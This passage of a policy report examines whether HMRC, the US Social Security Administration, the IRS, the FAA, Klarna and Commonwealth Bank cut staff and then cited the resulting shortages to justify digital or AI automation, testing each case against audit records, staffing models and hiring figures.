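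Digital services worked well where HMRC had prepared properly. A £6 million online service for Child Benefit cut the wait for a first payment on simple claims from about 20 days to three. Managers who knew the benefit well led the project and designed the service for complicated cases first.

### What HMRC intended

In February 2024 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that relies on the National Audit Office's work, blamed the "all-time low" in service on "conscious choices made by HMRC and HM Treasury", according to *Public Accounts Committee* (2024) by the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body. In *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts* (2025), published that January, the committee went beyond criticising spending choices and said HMRC had been too willing to let its phone services fail in the hope of forcing people online. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown,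 said HMRC seemed to be "degrading its own services as a matter of policy", according to Wired-Gov's *HMRC accused of deliberately poor service and damage to public confidence* (2025).

HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the claims "completely baseless" (BBC, *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*). He wrote to the committee that HMRC had always used its resources to get the best performance it could across all its services. Clifton-Brown replied that the audit reports and Harra's own evidence to MPs pointed to "a focus on degrading the phone service". *HMRC accused of damaging trust in the tax system* (2025), by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reports both letters. HMRC later rejected several of the committee's recommendations (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance*).

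HMRC deliberately made its phone lines less available to some callers. It played recorded messages directing people to the website, ended some calls after the message, and said it closed the Self Assessment line partly to promote digital services. It did this without knowing how many of those callers then solved their problem online. HMRC denies wanting the phone service to be poor.

One decision supports the denial. In 2023-24 HMRC moved £20 million from its transformation budget and obtained another £16 million from the Treasury to employ about 1,000 extra temporary customer service staff. Managers who wanted the phones to fail would have had little reason to do so. But HMRC had recognised in advance that the savings threatened its service targets. The record is therefore good evidence that HMRC knowingly put the service at risk, but weak evidence that it wanted the harm.

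### HMRC's recovery

The Treasury announced £51 million for HMRC's helplines within hours of the May 2024 audit, according to *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines* (Williams, 2024). Richard Wild of the Chartered Institute of Taxation said the money would only slow the cuts, because HMRC still had to find £116 million of new savings that year (*Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service, says NAO*, Tax Journal).

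HMRC's phone service still recovered. HMRC answered 66.4 percent of attempts to reach an adviser in 2023-24, 71.5 percent in 2024-25 and 85.1 percent in 2025-26. In 2025-26 it met its target for the first time since 2017-18, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), and the average wait fell to 12 minutes 35 seconds.

HMRC attributes the improvement to people having less need to call and to extra funding that paid for more advisers. Its figures do not separate the two effects. Calls fell by 13 percent in the final year, from 33.5 million to 29.1 million, which would have shortened the queue even with the same staff. ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* also shows that nearly half of callers still waited more than ten minutes. HMRC missed its other four customer-service targets, two of them narrowly, according to Tax Adviser's *HMRC data shows mixed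 results* (2026).

HMRC now wants at least 90 percent of its interactions with customers to be digital or automated by 2029-30. The share was 78 percent in 2025-26, up 1.8 points in a year, so it would have to rise by three points a year to reach the goal. HMRC estimates that digital services or guidance could have dealt with about two-thirds of the calls its advisers handled. Its estimate two years earlier was almost the same, so many people who could in principle use the website still prefer to phone, or find they have to.

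AI has a larger part in this next stage. HMRC announced plans for a new contact-centre system in 2024, according to ITPro's *HMRC continues digital transformation drive with Capgemini AI deal*, and chose an AI-based one in 2026. The system will go live in phases from 2026-27. The government's procurement site, Find a Tender, puts its estimated value at up to £600 million, including VAT, over a maximum of ten years. IT Brief UK reports that the system's main uses for now are guidance, automation and call routing rather than replacing advisers. HMRC began planning the system while its phone service was poor, but will introduce it to a service that has already recovered.

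### How Social Security counts a wait

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, has lost more than 7,000 employees since the start of 2025. It has also added an automated agent to its national phone line to answer common questions. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, has said the average wait fell from 42 minutes to under five. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked its inspector general, an independent auditor within the agency, to check them.

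The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) contains findings that both sides can cite. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and found that the published numbers were accurate and that service had improved. They also found that callers who took a callback waited an average of 108.6 minutes for it.

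Both findings are correct because the agency's main figure, the average speed of answer, covers only the time people spend actively holding. Callers who face an estimated wait of more than five minutes are offered a callback, and anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes. Suppose ten people call. Two hold for 20 minutes each, and eight accept callbacks that come an hour later. The average speed of answer is 40 minutes of holding divided by ten callers, or four minutes, but the callers waited an average of 52 minutes to speak to anyone.

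Employees spoke to about 33.1 million callers in fiscal 2025, and 23.8 million of them had taken a callback. The official average wait was 15 minutes, which excluded the time callers spent waiting to be called back. With that time included, callers waited an average of about 93 minutes between asking for a person and speaking to one.

Waiting an hour on hold is worse than waiting an hour for a callback, so it makes sense to measure the two separately. But the average speed of answer can fall because more people accept callbacks, even if nobody speaks to an employee any sooner. In July 2025 the Social Security Administration removed callback waits from its public website but kept tracking them. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its published figures to avoid discouraging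 people from calling. That may have been the reason, but the change hid the figure that best shows whether the agency has enough staff. When the audit appeared, the agency claimed vindication in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

The starting point of the comparison also makes the agency look better. The 42-minute average dates from November 2023, and it had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024, months before the staff cuts. The inspector general did not check the figures for that earlier year, which came mostly from an older phone system. The average then rose to 30 minutes in January 2025, when a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries brought a surge of calls. Part of the later fall therefore came from the end of that surge, which the agency had not caused.

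Even so, waits were shorter on every measure by the end of the year. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average callback wait fell from 109 minutes to 62, and the average wait on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19. Staffing changes help explain the improvement. The number of employees available for the phone line had fallen 13 percent by June 2025, from about 4,700 to just over 4,000, and the average speed of answer that month was 13.3 minutes, slightly worse than in October. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the line, and the average dropped to 7.5 minutes.

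These employees do none of their usual work, such as serving visitors, on the days they answer phones. Managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems in the field offices, but the inspector general did not audit those offices. The agency may have moved part of its shortage from the phone line to the front counter.

Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, and over the year it handled slightly more calls than employees did. The agency served 65 percent more callers than in fiscal 2024. The auditors' figures imply that automation accounts for all of that growth and that employees spoke to fewer people, though the comparison is rough because the phone system changed.

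It is unclear whether callers who dealt only with the automated system got what they needed. The chatbot can answer 74 common questions, but the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who spoke to an employee. Of those who responded, 87 percent said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. About 25 million other calls ended without any service, and the average wait times exclude them.

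The Social Security Administration (SSA) has claimed a saving of 2,500 work years. Even if that figure is correct, it would make up for only a little over a third of the employees the agency lost. The agency opened 1,000 posts in 2026. In January of that year, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) told it to improve its service by addressing the loss of staff.

### The IRS and the people who run its AI

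The IRS lost about a quarter of its employees between January and May 2025, shrinking from about 103,000 to 77,000, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. Officials at the IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, continued to describe AI as a way to raise efficiency and serve taxpayers better. In August 2025, the Treasury's chief information officer told all its IT organizations to start using approved AI tools immediately.

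The Government Accountability Office began auditing the IRS's use of AI in April 2024, which allowed its auditors to compare the agency before and after the cuts. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the agency's interest in AI was not a response to the shortage. The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, although some of the increase came from better record-keeping. A 2022 law had given the agency about $79 billion over several years, and the IRS planned to spend some of it on AI. Congress later withdrew or blocked about two-thirds of the funds.

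The cuts then removed many of the people on whom the AI depended:

- The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time.
- The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors.
- The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.
- The procurement office lost over 40 percent of its people, and about 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involved outside contracts.

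Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the agency's IT staff and 80 percent of its executives left during the year.

Losing other employees can also make AI less useful. Several IRS systems rank tax returns by the risk that something is wrong with them, and a person then decides whether to audit. One official told the auditors that the agency might not deploy one such model because it might have nobody left to carry out the audits. These models also learn from the results of past audits, so over time, fewer audits mean less evidence about which returns were wrong. When tax law changes and people start making new kinds of mistakes, the agency may be unable to retrain its models reliably.

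The Treasury's chief information officer wanted the IRS to buy more ready-made AI products that the government had already checked for security, which he thought would cost less than developing its own. Officials in the research unit agreed that such products could be sensible for some purposes. An agency that buys its AI needs fewer developers, but it still needs staff to negotiate contracts and check the results. The IRS had no plan for finding these staff, and officials had not identified the skills the agency needed. Its short-term hiring plans concentrated on customer support and audit staff.

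GAO warned that the cuts made AI projects more likely to fail, but it did not find that all of them had failed. The IRS's chatbots and voice bots had nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from 5 million a year earlier, though these counts do not show how many taxpayers got a correct answer. Uncertainty about automation also made it hard to plan staffing. The IRS was trying to replace paper processing with scanning, and in January 2026 officials still could not set a staffing target for processing returns, according to FedScoop.

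### The five tests

| | HMRC | Social Security | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the cut? | HMRC and the Treasury, through savings targets | The executive branch | The executive branch; Congress had also withdrawn funds |
| Cut before or after the plan to automate? | After the digital plan, before the AI contact centre | After the new phone system of August 2024 | After the AI programme began |
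| Reason at the time? | Savings and a move to digital services | Smaller, more efficient government | Smaller, more efficient government |
| Could it have rehired? | Yes, with funding | Yes, at least in part | Only within a hiring freeze |
| Did automation lead to further cuts? | HMRC planned a 14 percent cut on expected savings | No sign so far | No sign so far |

HMRC is the clearest case of self-created necessity, although it involved digital self-service rather than AI. The government and HMRC set the savings before the digital services had reduced the work, and HMRC then gave the resulting backlog as a reason to close phone lines and send people to those services. Rising demand and harder calls also contributed to the backlog, and the audit does not show how large it would have been without the cuts. The change was not permanent, because public criticism and new money brought the advisers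 back. The shortage of advisers was also within the government's control. HMRC has added more than 2,100 compliance staff since the autumn of 2024, so it could recruit in large numbers when ministers were willing to pay.

The Social Security case fits the pattern of self-created necessity less well. The agency had its new phone system before it cut staff, so the resulting shortage cannot have been the original reason for buying it. In mid-2025, managers turned to field office staff to reduce phone waits. The agency did worsen its own staff shortage, but the audit cannot show whether the agency expected automation to fill the gap, or whether shortening the phone queues worsened service for field office visitors.

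The government cut IRS staff and kept pressing for more AI, as the pattern predicts, but it also weakened the agency's ability to use AI. That makes a smooth handover less likely and leaves the agency short of both people and working systems. Rehiring is difficult largely because of the government's own rules. Under the hiring freeze, the IRS cannot use a special power to recruit data scientists quickly, and the government allows only one new employee for every four who leave. Lifting those rules would not bring everyone back. Officials told GAO that the gaps would be hard to close because of how employees had lost their jobs, the requirement to work in the office, and the new jobs many had already found.

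## Workforce records in air traffic control

The federal staff cuts of 2025 did not include air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed no probationary controllers that year and did not offer controllers the deal that paid other federal employees to resign. It was still short of controllers. In April 2026 it had about 11,000 certified controllers, while its two previous workforce plans had set a target of 14,633. In May it lowered the target to 12,563, and by November it was using an AI system to help manage traffic across the country. The causes of the shortage go back much further than the AI system, although this sequence of events looks like self-created necessity.

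### The 1981 strike and the automation that followed

In August 1981 about 13,000 controllers went on strike, which is illegal for federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out and barred the FAA from rehiring them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced schedule of flights running. The strikers began the shortage, but the government prolonged it by keeping the rehiring ban until 1993.

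Within months the FAA published a plan to rebuild air traffic control around new computers. The most ambitious part was software that would find conflicts between planned flight paths and work out instructions to avoid them. Each controller could then handle more aircraft, so the FAA would need fewer controllers for the same traffic. Engineers had been working on this idea before the strike, so the shortage did not produce it. In 1988 IBM won the main contract, for the Advanced Automation System. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion and the work was years late. The FAA cancelled parts of the programme and scaled back the rest.

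In the meantime, the FAA had to rebuild its workforce with people. It hired so many controllers in the early 1980s that they later reached retirement age together, and their retirements peaked in fiscal 2007, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. That wave has passed, so the strike explains little of today's shortage. The strike is still a useful precedent because the government lost most of a skilled workforce and expected automation to reduce the need for controllers, but had to hire and train replacements years before it signed the main contract for that automation.

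### Where the present shortage came from

The main cause of the controller shortage is that the FAA hired too few people. According to Robyn (2025), in *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them*, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed under its own staffing model from 2013 to 2023. In fiscal 2013 to 2015 alone, it hired 1,362 fewer people than it had planned. The number of controllers fell 13 percent between 2010 and 2024.

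The automatic budget cuts that began in 2013, the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018-19, and the pandemic together stopped hiring for more than a year and training for two years. Only the pandemic was outside the government's control. The FAA can fairly blame Congress and the White House for the budget cuts and shutdowns, but the government as a whole is still responsible for them.

The FAA was also slow to respond. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, which studied the shortage at Congress's direction, faulted the agency for not signalling until 2023-24 that it meant to reverse the losses. But hiring had risen every year since 2021, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025).

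Rising demand cannot explain much of the shortage. Traffic is 16 percent below its level in 2000, while the number of controllers, including trainees, is only 3 percent below. Part of the problem is that controllers are unevenly distributed. About 30 percent of facilities are more than 10 percent below the FAA's staffing target, and another 30 percent are more than 10 percent above it. Nineteen of the largest facilities are at least 15 percent short. Robyn adds that the understaffed large facilities account for 40 percent of flight delays and that the FAA should have moved more people to them.

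The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), blames the staffing model. Niles reports in *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue* that the union attributes the current shortage to the FAA's adoption of a similar plan twelve years ago. The model can explain only part of the shortage, because the FAA missed even the model's targets. A higher target would not have kept the training academy open during a shutdown, but it might have made the missed hiring look more alarming and prompted an earlier recovery.

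### How 14,633 became 12,563

To set a staffing target, the FAA first estimates how many controllers it needs at work on a busy day. It then multiplies that number by an availability factor, because controllers have days off, take leave and spend time in training and meetings. The formula is

availability factor = (2,087 ÷ *H*) × (7 ÷ 5)

where 2,087 is a full-time employee's paid hours in a year and *H* is the number of hours left for controlling traffic after leave and other duties. The 7 ÷ 5 is there because people work five days a week and the model has to cover seven. A tower that needs ten controllers on a busy day would need a staff of about 21 with a factor of 2.14, and about 19 with a factor of 1.87.

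The FAA lowered the factor from 2.14 to 1.87 in its 2026 plan. If the whole target scales with the factor, the new target of 12,563 would have been about 14,380 under the old factor (12,563 × 2.14 ÷ 1.87). The change of definition therefore reduced the calculated shortage by roughly 1,800 controllers. With 11,000 certified controllers, the shortage is about 1,560 against the new target and 3,630 against the previous target of 14,633.

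The word "lowered" needs some care, though, because the FAA had two staffing models. The 2.14 came from a model that its air traffic managers had developed with the union, and the FAA began including that model's results in its workforce plans in 2023. The FAA's finance office had its own model, with a factor of 1.82. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) compares the two:

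| | Joint FAA-union model | FAA finance model, 2024 | FAA plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available per controller per year | 1,367 | 1,602 | about 1,562 |
| Availability factor | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| Staffing target | 14,633 | 12,242 | 12,563 |
| Target divided by factor | 6,838 | 6,727 | 6,718 |

The last two figures in the first and last rows of the 2026 column are derived from the factor and the target. The bottom row is approximate for the finance model, since 119 facilities got their 2024 targets by a method that does not use the factor. Even so, all three versions imply almost the same number of controllers on a busy day. The dispute is almost entirely about how much of a controller's year is spent on things other than traffic. Scaling the finance office's 2024 target by the change in the factor from 1.82 to 1.87 gives 12,578, within 15 of the new target, so in effect the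 FAA dropped the joint model and returned to the finance model with a slightly larger allowance for that time.

The FAA's stated reason for the new plan was a study by the National Academies' Transportation Research Board. The study committee concluded that the FAA should use its own model, because the joint model cannot forecast how staffing needs will change with traffic. The FAA says the revised factor more accurately measures the time controllers have for traffic. NATCA had no part in the plan and was "surprised" by it, according to Tuquero's *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (2026). The union had already rejected the study in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025), which put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers.

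### Which allowance is right

Training, meetings and similar duties account for almost 90 percent of the difference between the two original factors. The joint model allows 336 hours a year for these duties, while the finance model allows 128. The finance model takes the 200 hours that controllers record on average and subtracts 72 that it assumes fit into quiet periods.

The National Academies found problems with both figures. They could not verify the 336 hours, which the working group based partly on rules and expectations about how much training controllers should get. The joint model assumes that controllers use all their sick leave, which they do not. It also calculates the time certified controllers spend training others from the number of trainees in a single year, so a temporary surge in hiring could raise the long-term target.

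The finance model's weakness matters more here. Its figure of 200 hours comes from timekeeping records that everyone involved considers incomplete, and the National Academies thought it was probably too low. Controllers at a short-staffed facility may skip or rush their training and take less annual leave than they would like. A model that uses past behaviour to measure what controllers need will count those lost hours as available for traffic, so a shortage can reduce the official estimate of how many people the facility needs, even if nobody intends it to.

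The new factor partly corrects the problem, since it allows about 40 more hours a year than the finance model did. But if the FAA had set aside all 200 recorded hours, instead of assuming that some fitted into quiet periods, the factor would have been about 1.91 and the target about 12,830. The National Academies could not verify that assumption either. The evidence supports a target between the FAA's and the union's, but is not enough to determine an exact figure.

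The FAA is also changing how it counts its staff. On the National Academies' advice, it will include trainees in each facility's staffing count, each as a fraction of a certified controller. This is sensible because trainees control traffic by themselves at positions where they have qualified, but it again makes the shortage look smaller.

### Five hours in an eight-hour shift

The FAA expects to close much of the remaining gap by getting more work from its current staff. Controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in fiscal 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. Local managers make schedules by hand, and the FAA wants to give them software that matches shifts to traffic. The FAA says that raising the average from four hours to five would add enough time to meet its staffing targets. That increase would let 11,000 controllers do the work of 13,750, which is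 more than the new target but less than the old one.

The workforce probably has some unused capacity. Overtime rose from 1.7 percent of working time in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, when it cost $259 million. It is odd to pay for that much overtime while controllers spend half of each shift away from traffic. NATCA says more than 41 percent of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. Uneven staffing and poor scheduling could explain both the overtime and the time away from traffic.

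But some of the slack may not exist. The timekeeping system records unassigned time as "available" by default, and the FAA has acknowledged that this category includes some training and meetings. The finance model also caps a facility's yearly average at five hours, adding posts wherever the average would be higher. In one passage of the plan, the FAA hopes for more than five. If better schedules remove the quiet periods in which controllers are supposed to train, the FAA will have to find time for training elsewhere, which will raise the availability factor.

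Michael McCormick, a professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University who helped develop the joint model, told Tuquero that the FAA would have to negotiate scheduling changes with the union. He also said the agency needs to hire more than 2,000 controllers a year for at least the next three years, whichever model it uses.

### How fast the FAA can rebuild

In fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008, after raising starting pay at its academy by nearly 30 percent and shortening the hiring process. It lost 1,460 people, including those who failed training, for a net gain of 568.

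Those 568 are mostly not yet controllers. Certification usually takes two to three years, and Robyn gives a range from 18 months to more than four years for the hardest facilities. The FAA's own forecasts show how slowly hiring turns into certified staff:

| End of fiscal year | Certified controllers | All controllers and trainees | Hires in the year | Losses in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10,694 | 14,832 | 2,028 | 1,460 |
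| 2026 | 10,968 | 15,321 | 2,200 | 1,711 |
| 2027 | 11,134 | 15,868 | 2,300 | 1,753 |
| 2028 | 11,312 | 16,425 | 2,400 | 1,843 |

The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028 and expects to end with 618 more certified controllers than it had in 2025. Academy losses will equal about a third of the number hired. Other hires will replace controllers who retire, resign or are promoted, and many will still be in training. At the end of 2028 the FAA would still be about 1,250 certified controllers below its new target. At the same pace, it would need another six years to reach that target and sixteen to reach the old one. The pace should improve, since facilities will by then have about 900 more trainees.

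When it released the plan, the FAA (2026) said it would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage". On these forecasts, hiring alone will not do that by 2028. The FAA comes within 200 controllers of its target if it counts certified controllers who are retraining after moving to another facility. Otherwise it depends on the extra hour per shift.

The FAA says training capacity is the main limit on growth, so more applicants would not speed it up much. The academy is short of instructors and classrooms. Members of Congress from Oklahoma, where the academy is based, blocked a bill to authorize a second one because they feared losing funds. After the academy, trainees need time with senior controllers, who have little to spare at an understaffed facility. A shortage of controllers therefore slows the training of new ones, with or without AI.

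Keeping trained controllers is faster than training new ones. The FAA paid about $12.3 million in bonuses, or around $31,000 each, to nearly 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired, though some would no doubt have stayed anyway. The government also kept adding to the shortage. When funding lapsed again at the start of fiscal 2026, the academy stayed open, but some candidates turned down jobs and some trainees left.

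### What the AI does

The FAA's main AI project is for managing traffic flow and has little to do with keeping aircraft apart. In June 2026 the agency chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, to build a new flow management system and an AI addition called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The twelve-year contract is worth up to $875.9 million, according to *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026).

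SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where too many flights will compete for the same airspace or runway and recommends different routes or departure times, mostly before takeoff. FAA traffic managers decide whether to accept the recommendations. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". The FAA has delegated only recommendations to SMART, and these concern planning rather than controllers' instructions to pilots. The conflict software of the 1980s would have involved much more delegation.

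Officials have mainly justified the system as a way to reduce delays. In the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new software would prevent thousands of delays and cancellations, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford listed a lighter workload for controllers among several benefits. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" and also presented it as support for controllers. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Duffy has argued elsewhere that he wants to give controllers more tools because people make mistakes. None of these arguments depends on a shortage of controllers. The FAA does connect technology to the shortage in its workforce plan, where it lists better use of staff and new technology alongside hiring and says that hiring alone will not be enough.

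NATCA has welcomed new technology more than the new target. In its 2025 statement attacking the National Academies' study, it praised Duffy's plans to modernize equipment and said it was working with him on them. NATCA considers the target wrong but expects it to do less damage because Duffy is interested in hiring and a 2024 law requires the FAA to hire as many controllers as it can.

Doubts about SMART have centred on testing. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 for an initial 90-day evaluation. In October, a group of House members asked the FAA to pause it and explain how it would perform in severe weather or an equipment failure, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. On 10 November, only 50 days into the evaluation, the FAA instead extended it to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. The FAA said SMART had by then helped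 to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. That is a small sample for judging a national system, since American controllers handle more than 44,000 flights a day.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had seen no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The letter also mentioned the nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, because the halt followed a telecommunications failure and SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

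The FAA has also been negotiating for the right to buy shares in Air Space Intelligence, but had reached no agreement by mid-October. If it succeeds, it will profit when the company does well, even though it must also decide whether SMART is safe enough to keep.

### Judging the case by the five tests

Government decisions caused much of the shortage. Shutdowns and budget cuts interrupted hiring, and the FAA took years to catch up, though the pandemic would have reduced staffing somewhat anyway. The shortage began well before SMART, and the hiring record contains no evidence that officials let staffing fall because they expected AI to replace controllers. At the time, they cited budgets and closures. The early 1980s are a closer example of self-created necessity, because the government dismissed its controllers and then promised a system that would need fewer of them, but the plans for automation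 predated the dismissals.

The FAA could have rehired in the 1980s and chose not to. Today it is recruiting about as fast as it can train people, so even with more money for salaries, most of the present staffing gap would remain for several years. The government could shorten that time by opening a second academy, hiring more instructors and ending shutdowns.

The last test is whether AI has led to further cuts, and so far it has not. The FAA's hiring targets rise every year to 2028. HMRC planned to cut its frontline staff because it expected digital services to reduce the work. The FAA has counted on gains from scheduling tools it does not yet have, but it has not reduced hiring in anticipation of those gains.

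SMART could still affect staffing without taking over a controller's job. The FAA bases much of its staffing target on a day busier than 90 percent of days in the year, and SMART is meant to spread traffic more evenly. If it works, the busiest periods will need fewer controllers and the target will fall. This would be more efficient as long as SMART kept running. During a long outage, the peaks would return to facilities that no longer had the staff for them, and the FAA would need two to three years to train more.

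## Company records and employer surveys in customer service

Call centre work is stressful and seldom pays well, and many centres have to replace a third or more of their agents each year. If a centre with 1,000 agents and an annual turnover of 35 percent stops hiring, it will have about 800 agents after six months and 650 after a year, without dismissing anyone. When the queues lengthen, the manager who froze hiring can truthfully say that the centre is short of agents and keeps losing them, and most listeners will assume that it can't find recruits.

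Outsourcing makes such a cut even harder to see. Many companies buy customer service from contractors, who employ the agents. When a company orders fewer hours from its contractor, it announces no layoffs, and the agents who lose their work were never on its staff.

New customer service agents usually need weeks of training, or longer if the products are complicated, compared with two to three years for an air traffic controller. A company can therefore reverse a bad staffing cut fairly quickly. A lasting shortage is hard to excuse, because a centre still short of agents a year later has probably not tried very hard to hire them.

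No public auditor checks these companies' call records the way the National Audit Office checks HMRC's. The evidence comes from press releases, interviews, unions and surveys, and many of the people who supply it have something to sell.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said the assistant resolved problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

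Klarna used the figure of 700 agents to describe how much work its AI assistant did, and did not say it had dismissed 700 people. It had dismissed about that many in May 2022, roughly a tenth of its employees, but that was before ChatGPT existed, and Klarna blamed inflation, the war in Ukraine and weak consumer confidence. Some later accounts seem to confuse the two numbers. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), connects the dismissals with the AI assistant.

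Klarna's workforce fell 38 percent, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026) repeats a May 2025 explanation from Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, that investment in AI accounted for part of the reduction and departures during a hiring freeze for the rest. These figures are a poor measure of customer service staffing, because most of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors.

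That same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, which led to "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a small pilot in which people would work remotely and on demand, an arrangement he compared to Uber, rather than inviting its former agents back to their old jobs. He hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas.

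Klarna also kept expanding its AI assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents, by the company's count, and had saved it $60 million. Klarna was adding a human option to a service that still relied mainly on AI, though the press often described the change as a retreat from AI. The company had different problems in 2026. *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported in August that its finance and marketing chiefs would leave and that its shares had plunged after a weaker forecast. In November, the company announced a second AI assistant, for shoppers, in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026).

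### Commonwealth Bank

The best-documented case, and the smallest, is that of Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, which put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted, checked their identity, answered simple questions such as balance requests, and passed other calls to a specialist. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Those 45 jobs were fewer than 2 percent of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

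Commonwealth Bank justified cutting 45 roles by saying its voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* notes that this was the first time the bank had openly tied redundancies to AI. The bank did not claim to be short of staff. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, it had about 220 frontline vacancies in its retail business at the time, so it could have offered the 45 people other work.

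But the union's members said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and on 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank told Information Age, a magazine for IT professionals, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other posts in the bank and leaving with a redundancy payment.

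The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, since the bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week from the agents while the total grew by more than that. But 2,000 calls a week was a weak justification for cutting 45 jobs. That is about nine calls a day for each job, and an agent can deal with nine balance enquiries in an hour or two. Even if each call took 15 minutes, 2,000 calls would fill only 500 hours, or about 13 full-time jobs. The bot may also have saved time by checking callers' identities before it passed them on. Outsiders cannot tell how much, and the union complained that the bank would not share its call figures even with the staff concerned.

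The bank made this cut within weeks of switching the bot on, before it knew whether the workload had fallen. When the staff shortage became obvious, it turned to people, first by using overtime and then by keeping the jobs.

Commonwealth Bank has made larger cuts since, mostly outside the call centres. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 jobs early in 2026, 176 technology and engineering jobs in July and 172 more technology jobs in September. The union puts the year's total above 1,000. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected have moved to other roles, so the number who lost their employment is well below the number of jobs cut. Its stated reason for the cuts has become vaguer. In 2025 it cited a particular bot, but in September 2026 it said "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve".

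Meanwhile, the bank is spending on both AI and people. Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a A$90 million programme to teach its staff new skills, and CX Today's *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* describes upgrades to its branches and to the links between its digital, phone and branch services. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, the bank has also decided to expand its use of an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support to more parts of its business.

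### Salesforce

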